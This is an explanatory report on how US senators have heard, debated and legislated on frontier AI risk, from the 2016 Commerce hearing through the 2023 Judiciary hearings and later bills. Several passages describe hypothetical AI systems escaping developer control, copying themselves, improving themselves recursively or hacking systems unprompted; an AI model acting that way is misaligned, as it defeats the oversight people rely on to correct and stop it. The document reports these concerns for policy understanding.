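# US Senators and Frontier AI Risk: What They Have Said, Heard and Passed

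## How a senator's concern becomes law

The United States Senate, the smaller chamber of Congress, has two members from each state. Since 2016, and far more often since 2023, senators have described advanced artificial intelligence as a possible catastrophe, questioned the people who build it and drafted bills to contain it. The concern crosses party lines. Around the start of December 2026, Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, called it "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts say nobody can control, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In November, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope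 to move quickly* reported his remark and also quoted John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, who said, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything."

Senators' warnings about frontier AI may not lead to a law even if no senator disputes the danger, because a bill can fail at half a dozen points in the Senate's process.

### Frontier models and the risks senators name

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. For a statute, drafters need a more precise definition that a company can check, so they often set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), sets it at 10^26 operations. HB 286, a Utah state bill that failed in 2026, used the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*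 (2026). The Utah bill reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year. A dangerous model trained with fewer operations would fall outside a law based on this threshold, because the number of operations doesn't measure what a model can do.

Senators worry most about weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. They fear that a model could coach someone with no laboratory training through making a dangerous pathogen. In September 2026, Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) wrote to congressional leaders about "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Agents are AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, which might happen if models designed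 their own successors faster than anyone could check them. In a letter of November 19, Senator Hickenlooper proposed that the Senate consider banning that practice, which the field calls recursive self-improvement (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

Cyberattacks and loss of control can overlap. If an AI agent breaks into a website nobody told it to attack, that is both a cyber incident and a small loss of control. "Catastrophic risk" is the umbrella term for all of this, meaning the risk of mass casualties or very large damage. But each bill sets its own threshold, so two senators who promise to address catastrophic risk may have different events in mind.

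### From introduction to signature

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. A senator does so by handing the text to clerks on the Senate floor, and the bill receives a number beginning with "S." *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan staff who advise members, describes the steps that follow. A bill expires at the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, so every AI bill still pending when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will have to start the process again.

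The bill then goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether the committee acts on it. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine. If the chair is interested, the committee may hold a hearing or a closed briefing, though neither is required. At a hearing, witnesses give short statements and senators take turns questioning them. At a closed briefing, senators hear from experts, companies or officials without the press or public present. The decisive step is the markup, a session in which committee members vote on amendments and then, by majority, on whether to send the bill to the full Senate. Chairs rarely schedule a markup if they expect to lose the vote.

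A bill that gets through markup goes on a calendar, and many bills go no further. The majority leader, whom the larger party elects, normally decides which ones the Senate will try to take up. He can ask for unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, or he can move to proceed to the bill. Sponsors cannot schedule a vote themselves, so Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to the leaders because they wanted one on their bill for a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems.

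Senators can filibuster the motion to proceed by prolonging debate, or threatening to, so that no final vote takes place. Most bills face at least two possible filibusters, one on that motion and another on the bill itself, as the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains. The Senate can end a filibuster through cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion to end debate, the Senate usually votes on it on the second day of session afterwards, and three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, must agree. The U.S. Senate's *Standing Rules of the Senate* then allow up to thirty more hours of consideration. The vote on passage comes only after that and takes a simple majority. Even a leader with 60 votes therefore needs days of floor time for one contested bill, which leaves less for judges, budgets and other business.

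The House of Representatives must pass identical text. A simple majority can move quickly there if its leaders want to, but in September 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess that ran past the election, Solender reported. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If he does neither, it becomes law unless Congress has adjourned in the meantime. In that case the bill dies, and Congress cannot override him. This exception matters most in a lame-duck session, the weeks between a November election and the seating of the new Congress.

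A bill can get through Congress quickly. In September 2026, Shelley Moore Capito (R-West Virginia) and others introduced a package to speed up federal permits for energy projects, with provisions on data centers. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it on November 9, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A later cloture vote went 70 to 27. The bill passed with less support, 62 to 33, on November 19, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026). The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). The bill had support from both parties and the president, and a place on the floor schedule. AI safety bills have lacked at least the support of the president,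 who has repeatedly said the technology needs little regulation.

### Five committees with a claim

No Senate committee has sole responsibility for AI. The following account comes from the May 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025), a guide for congressional staff from a group that campaigns on AI risk. The committee chairs were all Republicans, and they will lose those positions when Democrats take the majority in January 2027.

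| Committee | Chair and senior Democrat | Main claim on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Ted Cruz, Maria Cantwell | Interstate commerce and technology policy; the Federal Trade Commission; the standards agency NIST |
| Judiciary | Chuck Grassley, Dick Durbin | The Justice Department; a subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law |
| Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Rand Paul, Gary Peters | The cybersecurity agency CISA; the government's own workings |
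| Armed Services | Roger Wicker, Jack Reed | The Defense Department and military research |
| Intelligence | Tom Cotton, Mark Warner | The CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies |

Others have a foothold too. Banking, for instance, oversees export controls, and so the sale of AI chips abroad.

Several Senate committees share jurisdiction over AI, but a bill almost always goes only to the one whose subject predominates in it, so the way a sponsor frames a proposal helps decide which senators judge it. In the House, a bill can go to every committee with an interest. The Future of Life Institute credits Commerce with bills to write the government's AI testing institute into law, Judiciary with a plan for licensing advanced AI, and Homeland Security with a bill to make developers guard against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. These proposals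 would supervise much the same companies, but no single markup would compare them. The committees' powers also differ. By May 2026 the Homeland Security chair could subpoena witnesses without the senior Democrat's consent, while Cruz was still seeking that power at Commerce.

Committees also duplicate each other's work. On one Tuesday in September 2023, Judiciary and Commerce held AI hearings at the same hour, and senators who sat on both went back and forth between the rooms. Homeland Security held its own hearing that Thursday, according to Axios' *Lawmakers plug away at AI legislative work* (2023). Hickenlooper's remedy is a select committee that would work on AI alongside the existing ones. Cruz said that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense". A chair could be expected to object, but he has a point about expertise, because the standing committees have the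 staff who know the agencies.

### Four votes, or eleven

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November 2026 election gave Democrats 56 Senate seats and Republicans 44. Passing a bill takes 51 votes if everyone attends, so Democrats can win the final vote without Republicans. Ending debate takes 60 votes, so they need four Republicans to join them, plus one more for each Democrat who defects.

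Cloture, the vote to end debate, requires three-fifths of all senators, not just those present, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. On July 14, 2026, a motion to end debate on taking up the annual defense bill failed despite a 50 to 46 majority, ten votes short of the 60 it needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If all 100 senators vote, that is 67, so the 56 Democrats would need eleven Republicans to join them. Absences lower the threshold. If only 95 senators vote, it falls to 64, and eight Republicans would be enough provided all 56 Democrats are present. In the House, two-thirds of the full 435 members is 290. Democrats hold at least 259 seats there, so they would need up to 31 Republicans.

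An AI bill with 60 Senate votes, just enough to end a filibuster, would fall seven short of the 67 needed to override a veto if every senator voted. Successful overrides are rare, though the defense act for fiscal 2021 became law that way. In practice, the sponsors of an AI bill need either four Republican senators and a text the president will tolerate, or eleven Republican senators and several dozen more votes in the House.

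### The dispute over state law

Much of the bargaining over those votes concerns preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. States have passed their own AI rules while Congress has debated, and in March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace them. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that a bipartisan House proposal in June would have preempted state AI laws for three years.

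The FRONTIER Act is narrower. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption" in November, under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones.

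Utah's failed bill would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. If it had passed, section 9(b) as first written would have overridden that requirement. A federal floor would have preserved the requirement if it protected people better than the federal rule did, but someone, presumably a court, would have had to decide what "better" means. As of December 4, 2026, lawmakers had not agreed on whether to preempt state laws at all, the Associated Press reported.

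### The defense bill as a vehicle

Senators who cannot get floor time for a bill can try to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy each year and nearly always passes. The Senate approved the most recent one 77 to 20 in December 2025, the 65th year in a row that Congress had passed the act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate sends annual defense bill to Trump’s desk before Christmas* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites this regularity as one reason members attach measures that belong to other committees. Senate rules make this easier, since amendments there generally need not concern the subject of the bill.

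AI measures are often added to the defense bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported one such attempt in September 2026, and by November members of both parties wanted limits on chip exports in the fiscal 2027 act. But negotiators from the two chambers, mostly from the Armed Services committees, write the final text and can drop measures. Their explanatory statement includes a section for provisions they decided not to adopt.

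Added provisions can also make the bill harder to pass. Thornberry (2021), in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, warned that the bill's long streak of passage attracts controversial measures that cannot pass alone, and that polarization threatens a bill that depends on compromise. The fiscal 2027 bill supports his warning. The House attached a voter eligibility act to it and passed the result by only 216 to 212, eight days after the failed cloture vote in the Senate. In early December, a headline beside Defense Daily's *Navy Nominations Clear Committee, Top Two Excluded From En Bloc Vote* still described support for the bill as tenuous.

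### What senators can produce

Senators can act on a concern in several ways short of passing a law, and news coverage tends to blur them. A statement is a senator's own words, on the floor or to a reporter, and it binds nobody. In a letter, a senator makes a demand of a named recipient, who is usually free to ignore it. Hickenlooper sent his to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates for Democratic leader. A hearing requires a chair's decision and puts witnesses' answers on the public record, but it does not change the law.

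A framework sets out principles or an outline. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Cantwell released one on AI regulation in October 2026, with a role for federal testing. Her colleagues can learn from it what she might accept, but it has no clauses for them to vote on. An introduced bill does, so readers can learn far more from it about what a senator would require of a company. However, a senator can introduce a bill without any support, and few bills go further.

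After that, other people have to agree. A committee approves a bill by majority vote at a markup. The Commerce Committee approved ten AI measures in one session on July 31, 2024, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). Even a bill that the full Senate passes in a floor vote may not become law. On January 13, 2026, the Senate passed a bill to let victims of sexually explicit AI forgeries sue the people who make or spread them. In June, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as having passed only the Senate.

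Of the Senate's outputs, only enacted law can compel a developer or an agency to act, and a law can address AI without being titled as an AI law. For example, the defense act for fiscal 2025 includes a provision on keeping human action in any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute counts this provision as part of the Armed Services Committee's work on AI.

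## First hearings and first statutes, 2016 to 2022

Between 2016 and 2022, Congress commissioned studies of AI and told federal agencies to coordinate their work on it. In 2022 it also ordered an assessment of threats to human civilization, and that assessment came to include AI. The three main laws from this period all passed as parts of defense bills, and none required anything of the companies that build AI.

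### The hearing of November 2016

The Senate held its first hearing on AI, "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", on November 30, 2016. Ted Cruz, who in 2025 tried to stop states from regulating AI, chaired it as head of the Commerce Committee's subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness. Gary Peters of Michigan was the subcommittee's senior Democrat. In its notice, *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016), the committee promised a broad overview of the field, including its effects on commerce, and cited an October White House report that made 23 policy recommendations.

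The hearing had five witnesses, according to Robohub's *Commerce announces first artificial intelligence hearing today, livestream available* (2016). Eric Horvitz ran Microsoft's research lab in Redmond. He told the senators in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that he also co-chaired the Partnership on AI, a new industry body. Andrew Moore was dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Steve Chien worked on AI for spacecraft at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Andrew Futreal studied cancer genomics in Texas. The fifth was Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than a year old.

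Most of the reported discussion concerned competition and jobs. Cruz warned against "ceding leadership in developing artificial intelligence to China, Russia and other foreign governments", according to The Hill's *Overnight Tech*. Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, asked, "If a whole occupation is suddenly displaced, what do we do?" Inverse treated his question as the hearing's main topic. The Computing Research Association, which represents academic computer scientists, noted that members were particularly interested in removing barriers to innovation. Its *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016) also recorded their remark that technology moves much faster than policy, so the time to study the policies might be now.

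The Register (2016) reported that senators asked about long-term danger and raised Elon Musk's warning that AI researchers were "summoning the demon". Horvitz and Moore replied. Musk co-chaired OpenAI with Sam Altman at the time, and one of the witnesses worked there.

That witness addressed the subject indirectly. In his written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he told the senators that the field was moving from systems that do one thing extremely well to general ones that could solve many tasks and improvise when they ran into trouble. Researchers usually tested AI on a fixed set of data. Brockman argued that this would not work for systems that act in the world and change their surroundings, and he wanted the government to sponsor new contests. He also wanted it to monitor the whole field, forecast its progress and predict when significant applications would arrive. Advanced AI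 had seemed "just around the corner for decades", he argued, so officials needed data to tell real progress from hype.

Brockman said the internet's designers had treated security as an afterthought, and he asked senators to consider AI safety as early as possible. He cited a research agenda, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", whose lead author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. His only specific request on safety was for a government subcommittee to meet with industry so that companies would know what to measure. He did not ask for licensing, mandatory tests or any other regulation, and his testimony does not mention extinction or catastrophe.

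Cruz said he thought this was the first congressional hearing on AI and that it would not be the last. Another Commerce subcommittee held one on December 12, 2017, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019). Brockman was blunter when he testified to a House panel in June 2018. He said computing power had grown far more than the twelvefold increase Moore's law would have predicted for the same period, and he compared the coming change to the agricultural revolution. Without preparation, "we really could be caught unaware", he said, according to IPWatchdog (2018). Timothy Persons of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, replied that many people in the field were mildly skeptical about how soon general AI would appear, despite the growth in computing.

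### A commission and an initiative

Congress meanwhile legislated on AI through the annual defense bill. Section 1051 of the fiscal 2019 act, which President Trump signed in August 2018, created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The leaders of congressional committees chose twelve of its fifteen members. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it, and three of the five witnesses from Cruz's hearing (Horvitz, Moore and Chien) served on it.

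Congress asked the commission how the United States could develop AI for its security and defense needs. The mandate covered American competitiveness, foreign investment in AI, the workforce, data, ethics and the risks of military AI. Those risks included "escalation dynamics", the ways automated systems might turn a crisis into a war. This was the part of the mandate closest to extreme risk, since such a war could be nuclear. Congress did not ask the commission to study whether people might lose control of an advanced system, or whether AI could threaten human survival.

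The commission could only advise. In its final report of March 2021, it mostly urged the government to spend more and move faster, out of concern about China. But it also recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, a principle that reappeared in the defense act for fiscal 2025.

The National AI Initiative Act was part of the defense act for fiscal 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021, when the Senate completed the override of Trump's veto. He had objected to other parts of the bill. The AI provisions created a White House coordinating office, an interagency committee and an outside advisory committee, and authorized research institutes through the National Science Foundation. They also directed NIST, the federal standards agency, to write a framework for managing the risks of AI systems that would address qualities including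 safety and security.

NIST's framework was the part of the two laws most directly relevant to how companies build AI, but Congress made it voluntary. The law creating the initiative also set no threshold for an especially dangerous system and did not order a study of catastrophic or extinction risk.

### The Portman-Peters bill

On June 23, 2022, Peters and Rob Portman of Ohio introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. Peters chaired the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and Portman was its senior Republican. The announcement, *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared for Catastrophic Risks*, gave new diseases, biotechnology accidents, supervolcanoes and solar flares as its main examples of dangers, and added that the bill would help counter the abuse of AI "in ways that may pose a catastrophic risk".

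The committee approved the bill by voice vote on August 3, with ten of its fourteen members present, including Josh Hawley. The committee's press release announcing the vote gave AI more prominence. It now listed "AI systems gone awry" first among the events for which the government was unprepared, and Portman spoke of "runaway uses of emerging technology like artificial intelligence". The committee's formal report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), described the AI danger more narrowly, as people abusing the technology.

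The Congressional Record (2022) shows that by October Portman was among the sponsors of a long amendment that would add the act to the fiscal 2023 defense bill. The separate bill did not reach the Senate calendar until December 13. The Senate never took a recorded vote on the act alone, and did not need to, because negotiators had included a version of it in the defense bill, which became law on December 23.

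The law, now part of the U.S. Code, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The definition of a catastrophic or existential *threat* is broader and includes those that may produce "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", so an AI-run attack that brought down the electricity grid might qualify even if civilization was never in danger. The act does not name AI, but its examples of such threats end with intentional or accidental ones arising from "the use and development of emerging technologies".

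The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) contains the bill as Portman and Peters first wrote it, and comparing it with the enacted version shows how much changed.

| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The president, with a new interagency committee | The secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA, the disaster agency |
| Global catastrophic risk | Events that could "harm, set back, or destroy" civilization | Events that could "harm or set back" civilization |
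| Intelligence agencies | The director of national intelligence takes part; the president reviews early-warning systems | The director is not on the list; no such review |
| Keeping the government running | A separate report on existing plans | No separate report |
| Frequency of assessment | Once | Every ten years |
| Forecast of rising or falling risk | Next 30 years | Next 10 years |

Moving the work from the president to a cabinet department probably weakened it. A department can ask other departments for help but has little power over them, and the law's final section gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports.

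Congress wanted the assessment to include expert estimates of the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. It also wanted an analysis of each of the most worrying threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible", and a list of threats that included very unlikely ones. The secretary had to explain what limited the estimates, propose better methods and recommend legislation where appropriate. The first report was due by December 23, 2023, to the Armed Services committees of both chambers, the Senate Homeland Security Committee and the House Transportation Committee. The recipients did not include the Senate Commerce Committee, which claims broad jurisdiction over AI policy.

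The second half of the act required the secretary to write a strategy for meeting Americans' basic needs after a catastrophe, on the assumption that infrastructure had failed, state governments were largely inoperable and the military could do little to help. FEMA would then test the strategy in an exercise, and the secretary would report the results to Congress.

### What RAND concluded about AI

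The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned the assessment from a research center that RAND, a nonprofit policy institute, runs for the department. RAND announced the result in its newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on October 31, 2024, ten months after the secretary's first report was due. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the unclassified literature on six threats. It covered AI in place of the "emerging technologies" that Congress had named, and included synthetic biology under pandemics.

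They found that AI could worsen other catastrophes, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It could also destabilize governments, economies and critical infrastructure, and might result in "human disempowerment". They gave no probability for an AI-enabled catastrophe, calling its likelihood "deeply uncertain" and saying it depended partly on human decisions about how to build and use the systems.

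They could better estimate the likelihood of some other threats because geologists have a record of past events. They put supervolcanic eruptions at about one every 15,000 years and impacts by asteroids some three kilometers wide at about one every ten million years. Nuclear war has no such record, and the published estimates they cited of its likelihood this century ranged from negligible to above 80 percent. For AI, they found little empirical evidence on either likelihood or consequences, and little rigorous modeling to compensate. Eight years earlier, Brockman had asked the government to start collecting data on the field's progress.

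A senator could cite the phrase "deeply uncertain," which does not mean unlikely, on either side of an argument about regulation. The same is true of the recommendations. Willis and colleagues advised governments to develop plans once adequate evidence supports a risk assessment, which would favor waiting in the case of AI. They also advised adapting plans to uncertainties that research cannot resolve, which would favor acting sooner.

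They were more specific about the options for reducing the danger, which included building safe and trustworthy systems, keeping human oversight of AI decisions in high-risk areas, monitoring systems after release and being able to roll them back. They also listed, but did not endorse, the option to "pause AI development until safety protocols are established". Under response and recovery, they marked AI "not applicable" because nobody knew enough about how such a catastrophe would unfold.

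Congress devoted half of the act to response, but RAND's researchers had no response measures to suggest for AI. Their suggestions concerned prevention, which depends largely on what developers do, and the act gave the secretary no authority over developers. The ten-year cycle is also a weakness, because the next assessment is not due until December 2033 and a survey of the AI literature from 2024 will be of little use long before then.

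### Did Congress ignore the risk before ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, six years to the day after Cruz's hearing. By then Portman and Peters had introduced their bill, a Senate committee had approved it, and its text was in a proposed amendment to the defense bill. Congress had therefore begun to consider catastrophic risk before ChatGPT. At least two senators had taken the possibility of human extinction seriously enough to write it into a bill, and their committee had named AI as a possible cause.

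There is much less evidence that Congress was worried about AI in particular. Many members who voted for the defense act may not have known about the provision, which did not mention AI. The vague wording had some merit, since "emerging technologies" covers inventions nobody has thought of yet and was broad enough for RAND to study AI. But it also let members support the act without taking a position on AI.

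Senators could also support the bill without opposing the industry. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee certified that it would have "no regulatory impact", and the Congressional Budget Office found that it imposed no mandates on private companies. The commission had advised the government, and the AI initiative had organized federal research. None of these laws required a company training a frontier model at the end of 2022 to test it for dangerous abilities or tell the government that the model existed.

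## The public hearings of 2023

On May 16, 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators to require companies like his to get a license for their most powerful models. He was testifying before the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which Richard Blumenthal chaired and on which Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. The subcommittee heard a second panel on July 25, at the Judiciary Committee's fifth AI hearing of the year, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). In September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for an AI law that included licensing. Most of the framework had come up at the hearings, though some of it came from the senators rather than the witnesses.

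### Altman, Marcus and Montgomery in May

Blumenthal opened the May hearing with a recording that sounded like his own voice. Software had cloned it from his floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. He asked what would have happened if ChatGPT had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. Thirteen senators attended, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

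Altman was vague about what might go wrong. Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a critic of current AI, pointed out that Altman had never told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many ways. He gave no date for the more capable systems that worried him, saying only that they were "maybe not super far" away.

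When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses which rules they would write as king or queen for a day, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could take the license away. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, which might include checking whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Independent experts would audit the results.

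Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where to set the threshold for licensing. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing that goes into a model, though the figure would have to change as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model could do, such as change people's behavior or beliefs, or help create novel biological agents. The first example fits poorly with the rest of his testimony. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he did not want licensing for what models could do at the time, but he had already told Hawley that their ability to persuade and manipulate was among his greatest concerns.

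Marcus worried more about products people were already using. He described a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, and another that advised someone posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. He expected outsiders to use such systems to interfere in elections. He said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, might be 50 years away, and that machines that substantially improve themselves could arrive in two years or in 20. He asked for a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before a company offers a system to 100 million people. He also wanted an agency that could recall systems after release, and more money for safety research. Kennedy called the safety review proposal "a good one" but wasn't sure he agreed with it.

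Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, warned about bias and misinformation, which she treated as present problems. She asked for "precision regulation", under which Congress would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Companies would have to assess the impact of high-risk systems and tell people when they were dealing with AI. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* noted that she disagreed with Altman's and Marcus's proposals in her prepared remarks.

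Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license, and that he could not see how IBM could oppose an agency for a technology this important. Montgomery said that some AI tools might need a license. Hirono raised a more basic problem with Montgomery's approach of regulating AI only by its uses. The same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator may struggle to tell which rules apply. Montgomery later agreed with Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that she could imagine the need for a specialized monitoring agency.

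There was less support for a pause. Marcus had signed an open letter that called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. When Hawley asked about it, Marcus said he took the letter "spiritually, not literally" and would rather hold back mass deployment until developers had made a good case for safety. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, but he wanted safety standards instead of a fixed-length pause. Blumenthal worried that adversaries would keep developing AI during a pause. Booker thought a pause would not happen because nobody could enforce one.

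### Amodei, Bengio and Russell in July

Only five senators attended the July hearing, though its witnesses gave graver warnings and one witness attached a date to the warning. Four days earlier, the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them unspecific and unenforceable, according to the second transcript, which the Senate Judiciary Committee also published as *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

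Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, concentrated on biological weapons. His company had spent six months studying the danger with biosecurity experts. He said that some steps in making such a weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, which helps keep attacks rare. AI tools could already fill in some of those steps, he said, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that, if progress continued, they would fill in all of them within two to three years, allowing many more people to carry out a large-scale attack. He later told Hawley to aim for safeguards by 2025 or 2026, with some chance that they would be needed in 2024.

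The date gave senators something to plan around, but Amodei got it by extrapolating a trend. In his spoken testimony, he did not say how much the models of 2023 improved an attacker's chances, so senators had no baseline for judging the forecast. His first request was to secure the supply of chips and protect models from theft. His other requests partly addressed the missing baseline. He wanted developers to pass safety tests, including tests by outside and government experts, before they released a new model. He also wanted Congress to fund NIST to improve the tests, because without good measurement a regulator's approval would be a "rubber stamp". He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests.

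Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor whose research helped make modern AI possible, was more worried about loss of control. He and other researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but they now thought it could take a few years or a few decades. He told senators that five years would leave too little time to prepare. He asked for licenses, independent audits, legal liability, and as much spending on safety as the world spends on making AI more capable. Since some people would break any rules, he also wanted secure laboratories in several countries to develop defenses against rogue AI. He estimated that good regulation might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely. He did not give the probability he started from or explain the calculation, so legislators can learn little from the figure except that he was confident rules would help.

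Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained how people might lose control of AI. A system that pursues a badly chosen goal can do great harm by achieving it. He gave the example of social media algorithms that learned to manipulate users because companies had trained them to maximize clicks. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, posed a further problem because nobody knew what goals they had picked up from imitating people. In his written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023), he asked how people could keep power "forever" over entities that would eventually become more powerful than they are. He did not give the senators his own estimate of when that would happen.

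Russell supported an agency but put more weight on recalls. He wanted the government to remove a system from the market if it broke certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons, and to keep it off until the company could show that the violation would not happen again. He also wanted a kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. He thought it was no excuse for companies to say that such behavior was hard to prevent. A firm that could go out of business over a recall would have a strong reason to find out how its systems worked.

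Recall would not work for every model. Amodei explained that a developer can monitor how people use a model on its own servers and cut off those who misuse it, but cannot do so once it has released the model for anyone to download. Bengio wanted governments to stop further releases of the largest models. Blumenthal and Hawley had already written to Meta about its downloadable model, LLaMA.

### The case against a licensing agency

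Some of the strongest objections to licensing came from its supporters. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who wanted an agency, asked the May witnesses what could go wrong with one. Marcus named regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the companies it oversees. He worried that rules only large firms can afford to follow might keep small competitors out while doing little for safety. Altman shared the concern about small firms. He said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, leaving room for startups, independent researchers and developers who share their models openly.

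A threshold would protect a startup only while the startup stayed below it. A company that wanted to compete with OpenAI at the frontier would need the same license, with less money to get it. Altman told Booker that few companies would have the resources to train such models anyway, and that having fewer to watch had some safety benefits. He may be right, but he was conceding part of the objection, and Booker remained worried about concentrated corporate power.

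Hawley thought federal agencies were usually captured by the industries they regulated. He proposed instead to give anyone harmed by generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, a federal right to sue AI companies. Marcus replied that a lawsuit could take a decade and that existing law had gaps, for instance on misinformation spread in bulk by a foreign government. Hawley answered that the threat of a suit was itself powerful, and asked how IBM would like to face one for $100 billion. By July, Blumenthal was treating lawsuits as a check on an agency rather than a substitute for it, and all three witnesses nodded when he asked for their support.

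Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, also warned the May witnesses that their companies would "run circles around" any agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Russell's figures in July made this problem look harder to fix. He had seen estimates that investors were putting $10 billion a month into startups pursuing general AI, which he reckoned was about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. No agency could match that spending, which was another reason he wanted rules that would push companies to spend their own money on safety.

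The other main objection was that a debate about future systems would distract Congress from harms already happening. Montgomery said that, "agency or no agency", companies should answer now for AI that spreads election misinformation, and that existing regulators had authority to act. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, replied that those regulators lacked resources and many of the powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, raised bias and the neglect of languages other than English.

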